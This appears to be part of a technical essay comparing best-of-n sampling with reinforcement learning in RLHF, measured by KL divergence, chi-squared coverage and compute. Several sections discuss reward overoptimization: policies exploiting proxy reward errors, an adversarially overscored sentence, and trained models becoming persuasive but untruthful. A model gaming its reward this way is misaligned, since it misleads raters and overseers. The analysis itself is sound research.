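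The hybrid also shows that a modest gain in accuracy can involve a large KL. Each token RL-replace swaps in wasn't the original model's first choice, so its probability under that model was at most one half. Always choosing that token adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL. With about 250 swaps in an average response, RL-replace has a KL of at least 170 nats from the original model's sampling distribution. Best-of-n would need about 10⁷⁵ samples to reach that KL. Yet best-of-4 with a perfect checker has slightly higher accuracy than one attempt by RL-replace, at a KL of at most 0.64 nats.

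The trained model's own KL may be lower, because it doesn't choose the same token every time. The checker also needs the right answers, whereas the trained model solves new problems without a checker. But a few samples were already enough to get the accuracy that training added on these problems, so a need to reach distant responses can't explain a KL of this size.

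## Is it fair to compare the two methods at equal KL?

Comparing the two methods at equal KL is fair for measuring how much gold reward each gains for a given average departure from the reference policy. It's a poor way to judge which method has optimized harder, uses less compute or carries more risk. The usual calculation also overstates best-of-n's KL relative to RL's, so a more careful one would widen the KL gap between them.

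### What equal KL does not show

Gao and colleagues concluded from the gap that researchers should not use KL "to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms". At equal KL, PPO and best-of-n had different proxy rewards, and they started to overoptimize at different points. Both differences would be small if KL measured how hard a method had optimized the proxy reward. KL works much better as a measure of optimization within a single method, where gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies of different sizes.

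Equal KL doesn't mean that two methods have optimized equally. A policy at 10 nats may have gained a lot of reward or, if training mostly changed its style, almost none. This objection doesn't undermine the finding that reinforcement learning needs more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, because that comparison holds reward fixed rather than KL.

### What a limit on KL guarantees

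Researchers still use KL as a common budget. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared training on fresh samples from the current policy with training on a fixed set of responses. Fresh sampling needs more compute, but they chose not to make compute a main factor and compared the methods by KL instead. On four tasks, training on fresh samples generally gave a higher win rate at a given KL, and its peak win rate was also higher. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also treats KL as an "optimization budget". *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) uses KL to control how far soft best-of-n moves from the original model.

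One argument for this practice is that KL limits how much anything about the responses can change. Suppose some kind of response, such as an insult, has probability p under the reference policy and q under the optimized one. Then

$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A simpler limit is that the average of any score between 0 and 1 can rise by at most √(KL/2), by an inequality that Aminian and colleagues apply to soft best-of-n. This limit is 0.1 at 0.02 nats and reaches 1 at 2 nats. Such a score can't rise by more than 1 anyway, so the inequality doesn't constrain a policy at 12 nats, like the PPO policy in WebGPT.

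KL also only loosely limits how often a policy produces rare responses. At 3.6 nats, a policy could produce a one-in-a-million response up to 31% of the time. Best-of-100 has the same KL but makes no response more than 100 times as likely, so it returns that one at most 0.01% of the time. Two policies with equal KL can therefore differ by a factor of 3,000 in how often they produce the same rare response.

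The other argument for KL is that it approximates distance from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained only on responses where longer answers were better. It learns to reward length, and that rule fails once optimization makes answers much longer than any in the training data. Such a shift is less likely when KL is low, but KL can also be high without one, for example when a policy always writes "do not" instead of "don't".

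### The formula for best-of-n is only an upper bound

The usual formula can greatly overestimate the KL of best-of-n when the same response comes up repeatedly. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the model has two equally likely responses, one good and one bad, and the KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. Once best-of-n almost always returns the good response, more samples barely change the KL, but the formula's value keeps growing and reaches 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

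The formula also overstates the KL for real prompts that have an obvious short answer. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula's value was already well above the true KL at n = 20. The error is negligible for long answers because the model almost never generates the same one twice.

They also propose a better estimate. It needs only ε, the reference policy's probability of the response that best-of-n returned:

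$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big) + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

In the example with two responses and n = 10, this gives 0.687 nats. The true KL is 0.685, and the usual formula gives 1.40.

An upper bound on KL is enough to guarantee that a policy has not moved too far, but in a comparison of efficiency, it attributes KL to best-of-n that the method didn't use. Gao and colleagues' prompts included a riddle with a two-word answer, so their best-of-n curve probably overstates the KL on at least some prompts. Correcting this would move the curve to the left, further from PPO's.

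### Best-of-n spends the same KL on every prompt

Best-of-n with a fixed n uses about the same KL on every prompt. The most efficient policy uses more KL on prompts where rewards vary widely and less where all responses are about equally good.

Take two prompts whose rewards follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Best-of-10 raises the reward by 1.54 on the first and 0.154 on the second, an average of 0.85. Several other policies can reach the same average:

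| Policy | KL, wide prompt | KL, narrow prompt | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 on both | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Tilts with the same gain as best-of-10 on each prompt | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Best-of-14 on the wide prompt, one draw on the narrow one | 1.71 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Tilts with the same β on both | 1.40 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

The best allocation needs half the KL of best-of-10. Most of that saving comes from moving KL between prompts, and the rest from using the tilt. For bell-curve rewards, spending KL evenly across prompts needs more KL than the best allocation, by a factor equal to the average of σ² divided by the square of the average σ. That factor is 1.67 here, and it would be 1.25 if the standard deviations were 0.5 and 1.5.

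Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limitation, because it can change the model's responses a lot on one prompt and hardly at all on another. So PPO could in principle have reached the same average reward with less KL than best-of-n, but it used far more.

Varying n by prompt could remove much of best-of-n's handicap. In the table, using best-of-14 on one prompt and a single draw on the other takes 15 samples, while using best-of-10 on both takes 20. Choosing n well requires an estimate of how much rewards vary on each prompt, which a few initial draws could provide.

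Whether spreading KL evenly across prompts is a disadvantage depends on what the KL limit is for. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) sets the same limit for every prompt instead of limiting the average. A policy then can't offset a higher KL on one prompt with a lower KL on another, so best-of-10 should be compared with the tilt at 1.18 nats. This stricter limit makes sense if a large divergence on any single prompt would be a problem.

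The remaining inefficiency is also easy to reduce. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) set the number of samples to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution, then return the best response as usual. When rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this policy's KL is within 0.007 nats of the tilt's at the same average reward.

### A yardstick that gives rare responses more weight

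KL averages the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. A response that is 1,000 times as likely as before therefore counts as 6.9. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself, so the same response counts as 1,000. Adding one to this divergence gives the *coverage coefficient*:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

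*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that KL penalties are too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a learned proxy reward, and that chi-squared penalties work better. The coefficient C limits the damage those errors can do. If the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is ε, its average error on the optimized policy's responses is at most √C × ε.

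For best-of-n, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. For an exponential tilt of a bell curve with a KL of K nats, C is e^(2K). The table compares best-of-n with the tilt that has the same average reward.

| n | C for best-of-n | C for the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 540 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 37,000 |

The tilt has less KL than best-of-n in every row, but a higher coverage coefficient, C. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times more likely, which keeps C low, whereas the tilt makes a few of the highest-scoring responses far more likely. By this measure, best-of-n has a better target than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

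The gap between best-of-n and real trained policies also becomes much larger. C is always at least e^KL, so the WebGPT PPO policy, at 12 nats, had a C of at least 160,000, compared with about 32 for best-of-64. The error limit is 5.7ε for best-of-64 and at least about 400ε for the PPO policy, which is too high to guarantee anything useful. These limits describe the worst case, so PPO's actual errors may have been smaller.

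Theorists disagree about how to measure the performance of best-of-n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure average true reward and assume that the proxy has a small squared error. They prove that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable result, and that a sampling method based on chi-squared divergence reaches it. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that reward models learn from comparisons, so the size of a reward may mean little. They measure win rate instead, and assume that the proxy rarely misranks two responses. Under these conditions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse. Neither paper compares best-of-n with a trained policy.

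### Proxy reward, win rate and compute

Gao and colleagues suggest proxy reward as another basis for comparison because both methods optimize it directly. By this measure, best-of-n is slightly ahead at first and PPO is ahead later. This comparison shows how much of the apparent improvement is real, but not how much the policy had to change to achieve it.

Researchers can also compare the methods by win rate instead of average reward. This favours best-of-n, because its win rate is almost the highest possible at its KL, while reinforcement learning on raw scores optimises the average score, which is a slightly different objective.

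Even when neither method involves training, which one is better can depend on whether they are compared at equal compute or equal KL. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with *rewind-and-repeat*, which draws responses until one scores above a threshold. If one response in ten passes, rewind-and-repeat needs ten draws on average, has a KL of 2.30 nats and wins against the reference policy 95% of the time. Best-of-10 also needs ten draws, but has a KL of 1.40 nats and a win rate of 91%. So rewind-and-repeat is better at equal compute. At an equal KL of 1.40 nats, its win rate is only 88%, so best-of-n is better.

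Whether best-of-n or reinforcement learning takes less compute depends on how many answers the model will give. Suppose one draw from a trained policy is as good as best-of-4, and training generated 1.15 million responses, as a run of 9,000 steps with batches of 128 would. The policy saves three draws per answer, so it makes up for the responses generated in training after about 384,000 answers. If weight updates and scoring triple the compute used in training, it takes 1.15 million answers. A research team that needs a few thousand good answers should use best-of-n, while a heavily used product would quickly make up for the training compute.

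| Yardstick | What it compares | Method ahead |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Gold reward for a given average departure from the reference policy | Best-of-n, clearly |
| KL, with win rate as the outcome | How often responses beat the reference policy's | Best-of-n, by slightly more |
| Proxy reward | How much of the apparent gain is real | Best-of-n early, reinforcement learning later |
| Chi-squared divergence | Exposure to proxy errors on rare responses | Best-of-n, by a larger factor |
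| Compute per answer | Quality of a single draw | Reinforcement learning |
| Total compute | Cost including training | Depends on the number of answers |

### Does a higher KL make reinforcement learning riskier?

AI safety researchers argued about this in December 2022 in the comments on Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, on the AI Alignment Forum. One commenter, davidad, pointed out that human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive but invented explanation to "I don't know". In text written by people, impressive reasoning usually goes together with sound reasoning. Davidad argued that selecting among a model's outputs preserves this correlation, while reinforcement learning can break it by making answers impressive without making them sound.

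Buck replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ideally leads to the exponential tilt, which doesn't generally break such correlations more than best-of-n does. Which method does more harm at a given reward then depends on how the raters' scores relate to true quality. Buck also cited Gao and colleagues' finding that the two methods have similar gold rewards at equal proxy reward. Another commenter, LawrenceC, noted that reinforcement learning still has much more KL at that point. Davidad answered that this wasn't true with a KL penalty, but withdrew the comment after LawrenceC pointed out that Gao and colleagues' penalized runs also had more KL than best-of-n at the same proxy reward.

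Erik Jenner, another participant, gave an example that shows what the extra KL makes possible. In it, the proxy reward and true quality both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Best-of-1,000 raises the proxy reward by 3.24 and true quality by 1.62, at a KL of 5.9 nats. Training could instead raise the proxy reward by the same amount and leave true quality unchanged, which would take a KL of at least 7.0 nats, only slightly more.

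In general, if a policy raises the proxy reward by s and true quality by t, and the correlation is ρ, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \frac{s^2}{2} + \frac{(t-\rho s)^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}$$

The first term is the least KL that gives the rise in proxy reward. A policy with only this much KL must have t = ρs, so its true quality rises by the amount the correlation predicts. Any excess KL allows true quality to be higher or lower than that. With a correlation of 0.5 and 10 nats of excess KL, it could be up to 3.9 standard deviations above or below the predicted value.

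A higher KL therefore makes more harm possible, but it isn't evidence that harm has occurred. In the 2022 experiment, PPO's KL was high enough to allow a much lower gold reward than best-of-n at the same proxy reward, yet the difference was modest and eventually favoured PPO. That is reassuring only about average quality as the gold model measured it. Davidad was concerned about mistakes that human raters would also miss, which a gold model trained on human ratings can't detect.

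The participants also disagreed about how likely training is to break correlations. Sam Marks described a model that mixes three skills: being both truthful and persuasive, being only truthful, and being only persuasive. If the last skill is the most persuasive, training puts all the weight on it and the model stops being truthful, whereas selecting persuasive outputs still favours truthful ones. Paul Christiano objected that this happens because the model can't represent the distribution that selection would produce. He added that without a KL penalty, the result depends on the details of gradient descent, though the two methods seem quite similar in practice.

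LawrenceC also observed that reinforcement learning often finds text 30 or more nats from the reference policy, and that best-of-n would need about 10 trillion samples to go that far. But best-of-n with that many samples might not be safe either.

### High proxy reward at almost no KL

A low KL doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as in the earlier example where the share of rewards above x was 1/x³. The policy can raise its average reward by c by giving a total probability of c/t to responses that score above a large threshold t. As t rises, these responses become rarer under the reference policy, but c/t shrinks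 fast enough that the KL still approaches zero.

If those scores are errors and true quality is not heavy-tailed, true quality stays close to the reference policy's, however high the proxy reward climbs. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They prove a similar result for selecting responses whose proxy reward is above a threshold, where average true quality falls back to the reference policy's as the threshold rises. Selecting for extreme scores therefore doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors, but best-of-n with a small n rarely reaches those scores.

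LawrenceC's comments give a finite example with a million ordinary sentences, whose rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence that the reward model wrongly scores at 100,000. If all are equally likely to be sampled, best-of-100 returns the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 times, at a KL of 3.6 nats. An exponential tilt with β = 10,000 has a KL of only 0.2 nats but returns it 2% of the time. Lowering β to 7,000 raises this to 61%, while the average reward of the ordinary sentences is still only about 0.1 higher than without the tilt. Judged by KL alone, the tilt with β = 10,000 would seem much safer than best-of-100.

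Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. A 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2 looked roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, and the KL would be 13 nats because Llama is so unlikely to generate that sequence. Their search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out more extreme errors.

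Kwa and colleagues' theory predicts that if a proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Gao and colleagues instead saw gold reward, their stand-in for true quality, fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors and quality are not independent, so the responses a proxy overrates most are often bad ones.

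### What a fair comparison must report

A comparison of the two methods should let readers apply the yardstick that matters to them. At a minimum, it should include the following:

- Gold reward and proxy reward along the whole curve for each method, from the same reference policy and proxy. The ratio of KLs should be given at stated gold rewards that both methods reach before their peaks.
- KL in nats over whole responses, along with the estimator, the number of samples and the sampling temperature. For best-of-n, an estimate that allows for repeated responses should accompany the usual formula.
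- KL and reward gain for each prompt, as well as their averages. A version of best-of-n that varies n between prompts would show how much of its KL comes from even spending.
- How often each policy gives responses that have become more than, say, 1,000 times as likely. This share is zero for best-of-1,000, and it reveals rare departures that an average KL can hide.
- The range of settings tried for each method. Tang and colleagues used one fixed group of settings for training on fresh samples but pooled results from many settings for the fixed dataset, so tuning can't explain why fresh samples did better. A comparison with best-of-n should give PPO the same advantage.
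- The number of responses generated in training, the cost of the weight updates and the number of samples per answer, so that readers can work out which method is cheaper for their own use.
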